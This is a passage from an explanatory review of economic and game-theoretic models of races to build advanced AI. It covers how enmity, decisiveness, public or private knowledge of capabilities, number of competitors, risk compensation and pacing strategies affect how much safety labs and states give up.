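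As μ grows, close races become rarer, but races between two weak teams become rarer still. Armstrong and colleagues use this to explain why publicity is worse than secrecy when ability matters a lot. When teams know only their own capability, the risk is high only if the winner is weak. Both teams must then be weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². When capabilities are public, a high risk requires only that the teams be close, and the chance of that falls roughly as 1/μ. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the first chance to a quarter but the second only to about half.

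Publicity reduces the risk only in the last column of the table. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety that a known gap allows, up to the maximum of 1. A team that knows only its own capability becomes just a third safer, because it still cannot tell how close its rival is. At an enmity of 0.5, publicity is more dangerous than private knowledge only if μ is above about 1.7.

Armstrong and colleagues call their result an information hazard, Nick Bostrom's term for harm from true information. They suggest that teams should share what they know about their capabilities when enmity is low and ability matters little, and otherwise keep it secret. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

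### When luck can change the winner

The team with the highest score always wins in this model, even if it is ahead by a thousandth of a point. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with a chance of winning that rises with the lead in score:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score)).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A leader who is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 percent when it is 5, and 98 percent when it is 20. The 2013 model is the extreme case where *m* is infinite.

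Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is a version of an existing one, and less so when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. By this reasoning, an AI race would be more decisive if progress came mainly from adding computing power to known methods than if it depended on a new idea that any team might find first.

Lower decisiveness reduces the reward for cutting corners. If two rivals are equally capable and both know it, each chooses a safety level of 2/(*em*), up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, that is 0.2 when *m* is 10, 0.4 when *m* is 5 and 1, or complete safety, when *m* is 2 or less. The next table shows the solutions to the model's equations for an enmity of 1 and an *m* of 5, alongside those for a race that the higher score always wins.

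| Gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance that the laggard wins | Disaster risk | Disaster risk if the higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 31% | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 20% | 17% | 0% |

Luck makes the closest race much safer, because neither side can win just by being slightly more reckless. At a gap of 1, luck makes the race more dangerous, because it gives the laggard a chance of winning with a system that is probably unsafe. In the 2013 model, the leader could remove that danger by giving up a little safety, but it can't once luck plays a part.

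Emery-Xu and colleagues compare public knowledge of capabilities, private knowledge and no knowledge at an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is above. As *m* falls, rivals that know they are close quickly become more careful, because their chances of winning are the most sensitive to luck. Rivals that know only their own capability change less, because each still has to allow for many possible gaps. Knowing nothing is at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability at every value of *m*.

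An *m* of 6 is quite high. A team that dropped every precaution would then beat an equally capable, fully careful rival 99.8 percent of the time. If cutting corners gives a less certain advantage than that, these figures favor publishing capabilities.

The 2013 warning about publicity therefore depends on the assumptions that the team with the higher score is certain or nearly certain to win, that enmity is high, and that μ is large enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the first assumption and reach the opposite conclusion.

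They also relax the assumption that only the winner's system can cause harm. If part of the danger comes from the loser's system, risk rises whatever the teams know, because a team that cuts corners bears less of the added danger itself. For two teams that know nothing, with *e* = 1, μ = 2 and the higher score always winning, the risk rises from zero to 25 percent if the loser's safety level counts for a quarter of the total.

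Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure, and they illustrate it with the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year of effort would achieve. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast the remaining work accurately. Spending then rose steeply, and in 1945 the Americans carried out the first test although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have made its government more willing to take risks even if decisiveness had not changed.

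Their examples of public and private information have a similar weakness, in that they show a state hurrying but give less evidence of how much safety it gave up. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States sped up its own delayed program. In the missile race of the same years, secrecy let the US Air Force believe it was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly.

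### More competitors

A leader with several rivals mainly has to worry about the closest. In the 2013 model, adding teams shrinks the average gap between the top two. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, increasing the number of teams from two to five cuts that gap in half and raises the disaster risk from 42 to 67 percent when capabilities are public. The risk rises from 33 to 67 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and from 0 to 60 percent if no team knows any capability, including its own.

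More teams make the race safer in only one case, when μ is large and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, for example, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, since splitting them up would help only in such special cases. In this model, a merger between the top two teams would also remove the rival that forces the leader to hurry.

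*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) looks more closely at the number of competitors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which slows it down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

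They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago that a firm that stays out will suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is worth −20 to every firm, and is otherwise worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others. Building the AGI is then worth −2 on average, but if a rival builds it instead, the average is −8, so a firm that expects its rivals to continue will continue too. Such a firm could sincerely call for regulation of the whole industry while investing heavily in the race.

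The critical number of firms also affects whether limiting computing power makes AGI safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number, they also make it safer because firms can put more into both safety and speed, but above it they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests having fewer competitors and giving each enough support to work on safety.

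Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes make everyone better off by committing to a slower, safer path, because its rivals then slow down too. The effect may be small. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that rivals slow only part of the way when one lab holds back, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. It also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, provided that the industry's total danger does not depend on the number of labs.

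The same paper finds that if every lab published its research findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace they would choose together. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a leader that gave all its knowledge to the laggard would instead reduce the gap to zero, and both teams would drop all precautions. The results differ because an equal team in the 2013 model can win by cutting its safety. The later paper holds safety work fixed and lets labs compete only through research, so no lab gets ahead if everyone receives the findings immediately. Sharing would probably help less if labs could still release first by testing less.

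### One choice, made once

Fudenberg and Koh point out that models in which teams choose only once, such as the 2013 model, leave out questions of observing rivals and coordinating with them over time. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues has the same limitation.

In this model, the leader has to give up safety in advance in case the laggard rushes, because it cannot wait to see whether that happens. This may make the leader look more reckless than it would be in practice. A leader that could watch its rival might keep testing and cut corners only if the laggard did so first. How much this would help depends on how soon the leader learned of the rush and whether it could respond in time.

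Capabilities in these two models are also fixed, so a laggard cannot catch up through better research, and a leader cannot use its lead to get further ahead. There is therefore no difference in these models between a gap of 0.2 that is growing and one that is shrinking. In practice, a laggard that expected to catch up within a year would have less reason to take a large risk now than one that was falling further behind, which might see this as its last chance.

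The 2013 model also doesn't let either side wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies firms that choose when to deploy, and finds that competition can delay deployment as well as hasten it. If being first brings a large advantage, firms deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments, and then too few firms deploy. A laggard that can learn this way gains something from being second, so the leader might not have to give up as much safety to keep it behind as the 2013 model implies.

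## When the laggard gambles on an unsafe system

A laggard that is unlikely to win by waiting may still win with a system it does not yet understand. Stafford and colleagues work out when a state would take that gamble in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a November 2022 working draft. In their model, a close race is sometimes much safer than one with a clear leader.

### The rules of the race

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both states know both levels. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. Most of the results compare a gap, in which the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, with a tie, in which both are at level 2.

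In each period, a state either waits or tries to win a decisive advantage by deploying the technology. At level 2 it can deploy its strongest version or a weaker, safer one, but at level 1 it has only one version. An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly, in which case the race goes on.

A state's choice between a safer and a riskier version of a weapon includes how it uses the weapon as well as how it builds it. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, even if they could not reach him. This made them more likely to stop an invasion, but he knew it also made it more likely that someone would start a nuclear war by mistake.

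A state's strongest version carries what the paper calls the full risk of disaster, and the version one step below it carries a partial risk. At level 3, every attempt succeeds safely, so a state that gets there alone wins.

If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the stronger version goes first, and the other goes only if that attempt fails harmlessly. If the versions are equally strong, a coin toss decides which state goes first.

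A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −*e* if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster. Each payoff is 1 lower than in the 2013 model, so enmity, *e*, means the same in both.

### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

One of the paper's charts uses a full risk of 11 percent, a partial risk of 1 percent and a 1 percent chance per period of moving up a level. It varies enmity and the performance of the weaker technology, which is the chance that one attempt with it settles the race, whether by a win or by a disaster. At a performance of 0.13, the possible attempts are:

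| | Wins | Causes a disaster | Fails harmlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 2, weaker version** | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| **Level 2, strongest version** | 14% | 11% | 75% |
| **Level 1, only version** | 2% | 11% | 87% |

A laggard that deploys is thus more than five times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. If it caught up, it could deploy an equally powerful system with a 1 percent chance of disaster.

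Stafford and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by this performance, provided that the partial risk is low, the full risk is intermediate, and learning is either slow enough or fast enough. If this product is small, neither state deploys before one of them reaches level 3, and there is no risk. A tie is riskier than a gap when the product is in a middle range, but less risky when it is above that range.

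If two level states both wait, each loses half the time and so expects −*e*/2, where *e* is enmity. If one of them deploys its weaker version once, it has a 13 percent chance of settling the race and escaping that expected loss, but also a 1 percent chance of disaster. Deploying is therefore better than waiting when 0.13 × *e*/2 exceeds 0.01, which puts the lower boundary at an enmity of about 0.15. In general, early deployment starts when enmity times performance exceeds twice the partial risk.

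The upper boundary has no such formula. The proof shows only that the product of enmity and performance at the boundary is between 0.02 and 0.15. At a performance of 0.13, the boundary could therefore be at almost any enmity above 0.15. Solving the model numerically for these values puts it at an enmity of about 0.86.

| Enmity | Who deploys before level 3 | Disaster risk in a tie | Disaster risk in a gap |
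|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.18 | Level states only | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| 0.18 to 0.86 | Level states, or the leader | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Above 0.86 | Level states, or leader and laggard | 7.2% | 44% |

In the third row, the risk in a tie is only a few hundredths of a percentage point higher. So in this example, the closeness of the race hardly affects the risk over most of the middle range, but the risk changes sharply when the laggard starts to gamble.

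At an enmity of 0.9, its decision looks like this:

| | Disaster | Leader wins | Laggard wins | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laggard waits** | 7% | 90% | 3% | −0.10 | −0.88 |
| **Laggard gambles** | 44% | 48% | 9% | −0.51 | −0.87 |

By gambling, the laggard gains very little and does the leader enormous harm. If its attempt settles the race, the result is a disaster 11 times in 13 and a win the other 2, for an average value of −0.85. Waiting is worth slightly less, so the laggard gambles. At an enmity of 0.5, waiting would be worth −0.52 and the laggard would wait.

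In the model, a laggard that is far behind has technology that performs badly. If performance falls to 0.12, the laggard's chance of winning with one attempt halves to 1 percent, and it gambles only when enmity is above about 0.94. Below a performance of about 0.114, it waits at any enmity the model allows, because gambling would carry a large risk of disaster for almost no chance of winning. In this example, the laggard also waits whenever enmity is below about 0.74, even at the highest performance the chart covers.

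Stafford and colleagues therefore consider a capable but frustrated laggard dangerous. As a distant laggard improves, it becomes more reckless before it becomes more careful. They offer Russia, which has put more effort than other countries into tactical nuclear weapons, as a possible real-world example. People may behave similarly. Genakos and Pagliero, in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that competitors just behind the leaders took greater risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

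### Why the leader may hurry

A leader that expects the laggard to gamble may lose the race or suffer a disaster it did nothing to cause. It can reduce both dangers by winning first. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the reasoning behind a preventive attack, although neither state in their model can attack the other's program.

In the example above, the leader keeps using its weaker version whatever the laggard does, because the strongest version adds only two points to its chance of winning and ten to the chance of disaster. With other numbers the leader does change its behavior. Suppose that enmity is 0.6 and that learning is too slow to matter. The leader's weaker version wins 39 percent of the time and causes a disaster 1 percent of the time. Its strongest version wins 45 percent of the time and causes a disaster 20 percent of the time. The laggard's only version has a 20 percent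 chance of each. The model then gives these results:

| | Disaster | Laggard wins | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laggard waits, leader uses weaker version** | 3% | 0% | −0.03 | −0.61 |
| **Laggard gambles, leader uses weaker version** | 26% | 25% | −0.41 | −0.56 |
| **Laggard gambles, leader uses strongest version** | 34% | 9% | −0.39 | −0.68 |

The laggard would not keep waiting, as it does in the first row, because gambling improves its payoff from −0.61 to −0.56. The leader then does slightly better with its strongest version, which always goes first and usually ends the race before the laggard gets a turn. The laggard still prefers to gamble, since waiting would now give it −0.72. Both states end up worse off than in the first row.

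In this example the leader's haste makes a disaster more likely overall. The danger from the laggard's system falls from 25 percent to 9 percent, but the danger from the leader's own system rises from about 1 percent to 25 percent. The leader accepts this because haste also makes it much less likely to lose.

### Making the strongest version safer

If states hold back because a technology is dangerous, making it safer may lead them to use it, an effect called risk compensation. This differs from moral hazard, in which someone takes more risk because others will bear the harm. In risk compensation, the harm falls on the same parties as before but has become less likely.

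Stafford and colleagues illustrate it with another set of numbers, in which learning is much faster and attempts usually succeed. A state has a 25 percent chance of moving up a level each period. At level 2, the weaker version settles the race half the time and has a 5 percent chance of disaster, while the strongest version almost always settles it. The table gives the model's solutions for a race that starts with a gap.

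| Full risk | Overall disaster risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall disaster risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

At an enmity of 0.3 and a full risk of 25 percent, both states wait while one is ahead of the other. If the laggard catches up, both deploy their weaker versions. If researchers reduce the full risk to 15 percent, both states deploy their strongest versions immediately, and the overall risk quadruples. Even if researchers reduce the full risk to 10 percent, the overall risk is almost three times what it was at 25 percent.

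The leader's behavior changes partly because of what it expects to happen if the laggard catches up. When the full risk is high, the leader knows that the laggard would use the weaker version, so it has little to fear from a tie and can wait. When the full risk is lower, both would use their strongest versions in a tie, so the leader has a reason to finish before the laggard catches up.

At an enmity of 0.6, the jump in risk comes earlier, somewhere between a full risk of 35 and 25 percent. Reducing the full risk further, from 25 to 15 percent, lowers the overall risk because both states are already deploying their strongest versions. When enmity is high, safety research therefore needs to achieve less before it reduces the overall risk. A partial improvement is more likely to do harm between friendlier rivals, who might otherwise have held back.

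Fully autonomous weapons are a possible case. Stafford and colleagues note that major militaries had refrained from fielding them for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. Modest safety improvements might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough while substantial dangers remained. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until they greatly reduce the danger, or try to make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

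This advice depends on knowing what rivals would do without the research. If a company is going to release its strongest system anyway, withholding a safety method only makes that release more dangerous. The model also assumes that the states know the risk of disaster. Research showing that a system is more dangerous than its developer believed could discourage deployment.

### Taking risks from behind

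Economists had studied risk-taking by players who are behind in contests without a shared disaster. In *Go for broke or play it safe?*, Anderson and Cabral (2007) modeled two players who can change how variable their progress is but not its average speed. If the players are patient, they take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead.

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) explains why a leader prefers the gap to stay as it is while a laggard wants it to change. The leader would lose more by being caught than it would gain by extending its lead, whereas the laggard would gain more by catching up than it would lose by falling further behind.

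In his example, two laboratories looking for a better superconductor each choose a ceramic to test. If both test the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap does not change. The laggard therefore tends to test the other ceramic, even if it is slightly less promising. The laggard then falls further behind on average, but has a better chance of catching up than if it had copied the leader. Similarly, in a sailing race between two boats, the leading boat copies the other's course so that both get the same wind.

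A laggard's gamble can be safe. An AI company that is behind might bet on an unusual design that its larger rivals have ignored. If the design fails, the company loses the money it spent on it, and nobody else is harmed.

*Hail Mary Pass* models a contest in which players must keep paying to stay in and only the leader can make the final discovery. The laggard can choose steady progress or a risky method that may be worse on average. If it chose steady progress, the leader could do the same and the gap would never close, so the laggard would be paying for a race it could not win. It therefore uses the risky method for as long as it stays in, however poor that method is, and quits when the gap becomes too wide. The gap at which it quits increases without limit as the prize grows.

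A laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* would suffer from the disaster too, so when enmity is low it turns down gambles that a laggard in an ordinary contest would take. But it loses nothing by staying in the race, so when it is very far behind, it waits rather than quits. It may become dangerous later if it closes part of the gap.

The rule that laggards gamble and leaders play it safe has exceptions. In Cabral's model, both laboratories choose the same ceramic if it is much better than the alternative. Anderson and Cabral give a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead, so that one of them soon becomes dominant.

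*Hail Mary Pass* contains an exception that matters more for a race with a clear leader. The leader also uses the risky method when the laggard is close to quitting, if that method is somewhat better on average than the steady one but not good enough to be worth the risk without a rival. A lucky result would drive the laggard out, and the lead is large enough to absorb an unlucky one. An AI company with a comfortable lead might therefore have a reason to take chances when its rival seems ready to give up.

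The finance professor Suleyman Basak models competing fund managers who cannot bet on falling prices by selling borrowed shares. In his model, the managers ahead at mid-year, not those behind, choose the more volatile portfolios. Several empirical studies have found the same pattern. How a laggard behaves therefore depends partly on which risks it can take.

### Three assumptions

The results in *Safety Not Guaranteed* require enmity (*e*) to be below 1, but a state can still be very reckless within that limit. If a state were certain to lose by waiting, but could win by going ahead unless its system caused a disaster, it would accept any chance of disaster smaller than *e*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the simple case above, an enmity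 just over 0.1 would be enough for a state to accept a 10 percent risk.

If enmity could exceed 1, a long lead would no longer restrain the laggard. In the example with a full risk of 11 percent, a laggard with no chance of winning would deploy once enmity was slightly above 1, because it would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. It is uncertain whether any government or company has such preferences. Leaders without them might still act as if enmity were above 1 if they believed that defeat would destroy their country or that the disaster would mostly harm others.

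The model also gives both states the same fixed chance of moving up a level and treats research as free, so neither can spend more to learn faster, even though the leader has greater resources. In the example where that chance is 1 percent per period, a state needs 100 periods on average to move up one level, while an attempt has a 13 percent chance of settling the race at once. The laggard has little reason to wait, since it would then win only 3 percent of the time. A laggard that learned faster than its rival would have more reason to wait.

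Stafford and colleagues expect that if research were costly and a laggard could give up, effort and corner-cutting would peak near the point where the laggard would give up. They also consider whether a state might deploy early just to escape the cost of racing, but think this would be rare. States can usually invest in some other source of power, and it is hard to find a past research race whose cost became unsustainable.

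Stafford and colleagues' focus on the least risky equilibrium may be their most optimistic assumption. When enmity is 0.1 in their main example, two evenly matched states can both wait for level 3, and neither gains by deploying first. But both deploying their weaker versions is also an equilibrium, with a 7 percent risk of disaster. If a state expects its rival to deploy, waiting would give the rival more chances to win, and the rival's system would still be dangerous. The states can therefore avoid early deployment if each trusts the other to wait. Stafford and colleagues describe their results as best cases, and find that the safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate.

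### Extensions and advice to third countries

Stafford and colleagues check their main results in three other versions of the model. In one, a disaster harms only the state that causes it, so the leader no longer has to hurry to prevent the laggard's disaster. The race is still dangerous because each state wants to avoid losing. As an example, they cite the American military's rapid change from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents in the United States killed more than 15,000 people.

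The results are similar if the technology never becomes completely safe, even at level 3. This version also allows a gap of two levels, which is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity is high and the weaker technology performs well. A longer lead is therefore not always safer, since the danger depends on whether the laggard's technology is good enough to tempt it.

With three states, one leader and two laggards are the safest combination when enmity or performance is low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. Adding competitors probably also makes evenly matched rivals less patient in general, since each is less likely to be the first to reach a version that is both safe and effective.

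These results suggest that other countries might reduce the danger from a gap between the United States and China by helping the laggard catch up, so that it could compete without being reckless, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stopped trying. But assistance that moves a distant laggard only part of the way forward may increase the danger by giving it a system good enough to gamble with, and spying could do the same. In the companion model by Stafford and Trager, the leader shares other discoveries in return for the laggard's restraint. When the rewards for leading are high, that bargain also depends on the size of the gap.

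Stafford and colleagues caution against using their model to decide how large a gap should be. Reducing enmity is a more dependable policy, because in their model it never increases the lowest risk the states can achieve. They suggest institutions that help rivals trust each other, or rewards and penalties that discourage both from deploying an especially dangerous technology. An outside government trying to manage the gap would need to know how capable the laggard was and how badly it wanted to win, and a mistake about either could lead a waiting laggard to gamble.

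## When the leader can afford to slow down

In the models of AI development by Armstrong and colleagues and by Stafford and colleagues, the leader cannot choose how fast it advances. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed at any time. A leader can therefore slow down until safety research catches up, as public calls for "pacing" in 2026 asked developers to do. Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends largely on what the laggard will do once it draws level.

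### Keeping pace with safety

Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Development itself costs nothing. The safety threshold is the highest capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, and it advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than full speed. A firm paces when it advances along the threshold at speed *g*, and races when it goes at full speed.

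The danger depends only on the frontier, which is the capability of the more advanced firm. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and generally becomes more likely the further the frontier is above the threshold. A pause does not end the danger immediately, because existing systems remain above the threshold until safety reaches their level. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

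Until then, a firm with capability *A* and a rival at *A′* earns profits at the rate exp(α*A* − β*A′*). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3 per period. If a period lasts ten years, a firm at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 10 percent a year. Both firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, and safety advances at half a firm's top speed.

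In this case the danger is proportional to the distance above the threshold. A firm that keeps racing past the threshold faces a disaster risk of about 3 percent a year after one year and about 6 percent a year after two. The race has a one in three chance of ending in disaster within five years, and a four in five chance within ten.

The danger grows during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an effective hazard, the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the growing risk. Here the effective hazard is 0.9 per period, or 9 percent a year. It is much lower than the risk late in the race because the firms care less about profits that far in the future.

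### The pacing strategy

The cooperative strategy in this model tells each firm what to do in every position:

- If it is behind, it races until it is level.
- If it is ahead, it does whatever pays best against a laggard that is racing to catch up. It may slow down at once, race on for a while and then pause, or race forever.
- If the firms are level and below the threshold, both race up to it and then pace. If they are somewhat above it, both pause until safety arrives. If they are far above it, both race, because a long wait would cost too much profit and leave them exposed to the danger for most of it anyway.

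A leader already above the threshold may keep racing before it pauses, because the extra capability earns more during the pause. If the danger is the same at every distance above the threshold, this delay is never worthwhile, so the leader either slows at once or never slows.

Cooperation requires the laggard to race because the leader gives up profit for as long as it waits. A slower laggard would prolong the wait and make it less attractive to the leader.

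### Two cutoffs

A firm that races instead of pacing adds 1 − *g* to its speed. In the example, its profits then grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 per period if its rival does the same, and by (1 − *g*)α = 1 if its rival's speed does not change. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem compares the effective hazard with these two numbers. It concerns Markov-perfect equilibria, in which firms respond only to the current position.

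| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing at all times is an equilibrium. Level firms at the threshold never pace forever. |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and the pacing strategy are both equilibria. |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | The pacing strategy is an equilibrium. Racing at all times is not. |

Below the lower cutoff, cooperation fails because each firm can do better by racing. A firm that races from a tie does not fall behind, so its rival can be no more advanced, and create no more danger, than if both were racing. The firm therefore gets at least as much as it would from a joint race, which at this level of hazard is more than it would get if both paced.

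The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, which falls between the cutoffs. When the firms are tied at the threshold, joint pacing is worth 0.400 periods of profit at the starting rate to each firm, and joint racing is worth 0.345. With ten-year periods, that is 4 years' profit and about 3.4. Both firms would rather pace together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own.

### Will the laggard stop once it is level?

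Suppose one firm is at the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind, which is one year's work at full speed. If the leader paces and the laggard races, the gap closes in two years. The leader's payoff depends on what happens after that.

| | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|
| **Both race from the start** | 0.3448 |
| **Leader paces until the laggard is level, then both race** | 0.3396 |
| **Leader paces until the laggard is level, then both pace** | 0.370 |

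A leader that slows down loses its lead. It gains permanent safety if its rival will also slow down after catching up, but only two safe years if the rival will never stop rushing, which leaves the leader slightly worse off than if it had not slowed down.

In all of these cases, the laggard races for as long as it is behind, whereas in the 1983 patent race it would have given up. To know whether it can safely slow down, a leader has to judge what the laggard will do after catching up, and it can't infer that from the size of the gap.

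A larger lead requires the leader to give up more, because the rival takes longer to catch up and the leader earns less until cooperation begins. In the example, slowing down for a cooperative rival is worthwhile only if the lead is below about 0.29, or three years' work. A leader further ahead than that keeps racing, even if it is certain that the laggard would stop once it caught up.

When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold slows down however large its lead is, even if the laggard will never stop. Only the leader's capability creates danger, so slowing down makes both firms safe until the laggard catches up. At that level of hazard, those safe years alone are worth the lost profit. A firm that is level with its rival cannot do the same, because the rival would carry the frontier forward without it. A lead can therefore reduce the danger here by letting the leader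 hold the frontier still, rather than by discouraging anyone.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favor pacing. Faster safety progress does so even though it makes racing less dangerous, because it reduces the speed advantage of racing by more. But it does not always rule out racing. In the example, each year's work above the threshold adds 6.4 percentage points to the annual risk. If each year's work added less than 4 points, racing at all times would remain an equilibrium even if safety advanced almost as fast as the firms.

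Some of the model's assumptions make slowing down look easier than it probably is. Progress involves no luck and both firms have the same top speed, so the laggard can never jump past a leader that has paused and is ready to resume. Each firm also always sees the other's capability, and Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing is harder to sustain when new systems stay hidden until deployment. Other assumptions make slowing down look harder. The firms count only their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier if they also cared about harm to others. A pause in the model also doesn't speed up safety research, though a real leader could move staff and computing power to it.

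### Cooperation with a memory

Fudenberg and Koh also study subgame-perfect equilibria, in which firms can remember who broke a promise. The simplest is a pact in which both firms pace until one breaks it, then race forever. If the danger can never exceed the upper cutoff, this pact holds exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. That is the same condition as before, so the threat of a permanent race doesn't make pacing from a tie any easier to sustain.

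Memory does make other bargains possible, and some are more dangerous. Suppose the risk is the same at every distance above the threshold and lies between the cutoffs, and a firm's own progress raises its profits faster than discounting and the risk of disaster reduce them. The firms can then take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept a risk of disaster that pacing would have avoided.

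Fudenberg and Koh also report results that hold in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. When the danger is low and the firms discount the future heavily enough, firms that start level at the threshold always race. When the danger is high, they cannot race forever, because a firm can protect itself by pausing. Its rival then leads and controls the frontier, and has reason to be careful because a disaster would ruin it too.

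A firm will not accept an equilibrium that gives it less than it could get this way. This limits how dangerous any equilibrium can be. The proof of this limit assumes that safety advances at more than half of full speed and that the discount rate exceeds α, so it does not cover the example above.

### When waiting makes nobody safer

That protection works only if a pause can change the rival's behavior. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes it cannot and finds that fear of disaster then has no effect on the decision to deploy.

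In this model, two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π its system is safe and it wins a prize *V*. Otherwise a disaster costs each state *D*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state deploys whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, regardless of *D*. A greater chance of disaster makes it slightly more hesitant, but only because the prize is less likely.

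Suppose, with invented numbers, that π is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *V* is 20.

| Cost of disaster | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Prizes for which a state deploys at an expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −14 | −20 | 12.5 to 37.5 |
| 1,000 | −194 | −200 | 12.5 to 262.5 |

Deploying is better by 6 in both cases, even though the state expects a loss from it. The paper calls the range of prizes in the last column the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this range without making either state more reluctant to deploy.

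The result depends entirely on the assumption that a state that waits suffers the disaster anyway. If it holds back, its rival deploys at the same moment, with a system just as likely to fail. The paper assumes the race is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as a given rather than a choice. It contrasts this with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which states decide before the race whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from the disaster would exceed the first mover's gain.

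Suppose instead that when one state waits, the other might wait too, in which case neither gains nor loses anything. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, waiting is the better choice when the rival is less than 70 percent likely to go ahead. If the loss would be 1,000, waiting is better when that likelihood is below 97 percent. The prospect of a large enough disaster therefore deters a state unless it is almost certain that its rival will go ahead anyway.

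The cost of disaster also matters if one state trusts its own system more than its rival's, but then a higher cost encourages that state to deploy sooner. If the rival's system is safe with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, the advantage of deploying first rises from 6 to 16 when the disaster costs 100, and from 6 to 106 when it costs 1,000. The paper calls this increase a "saviour premium".

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race toward an AGI with negative expected value only when enough firms are competing. Here, two states are enough to cause a race because the rival is certain to deploy.

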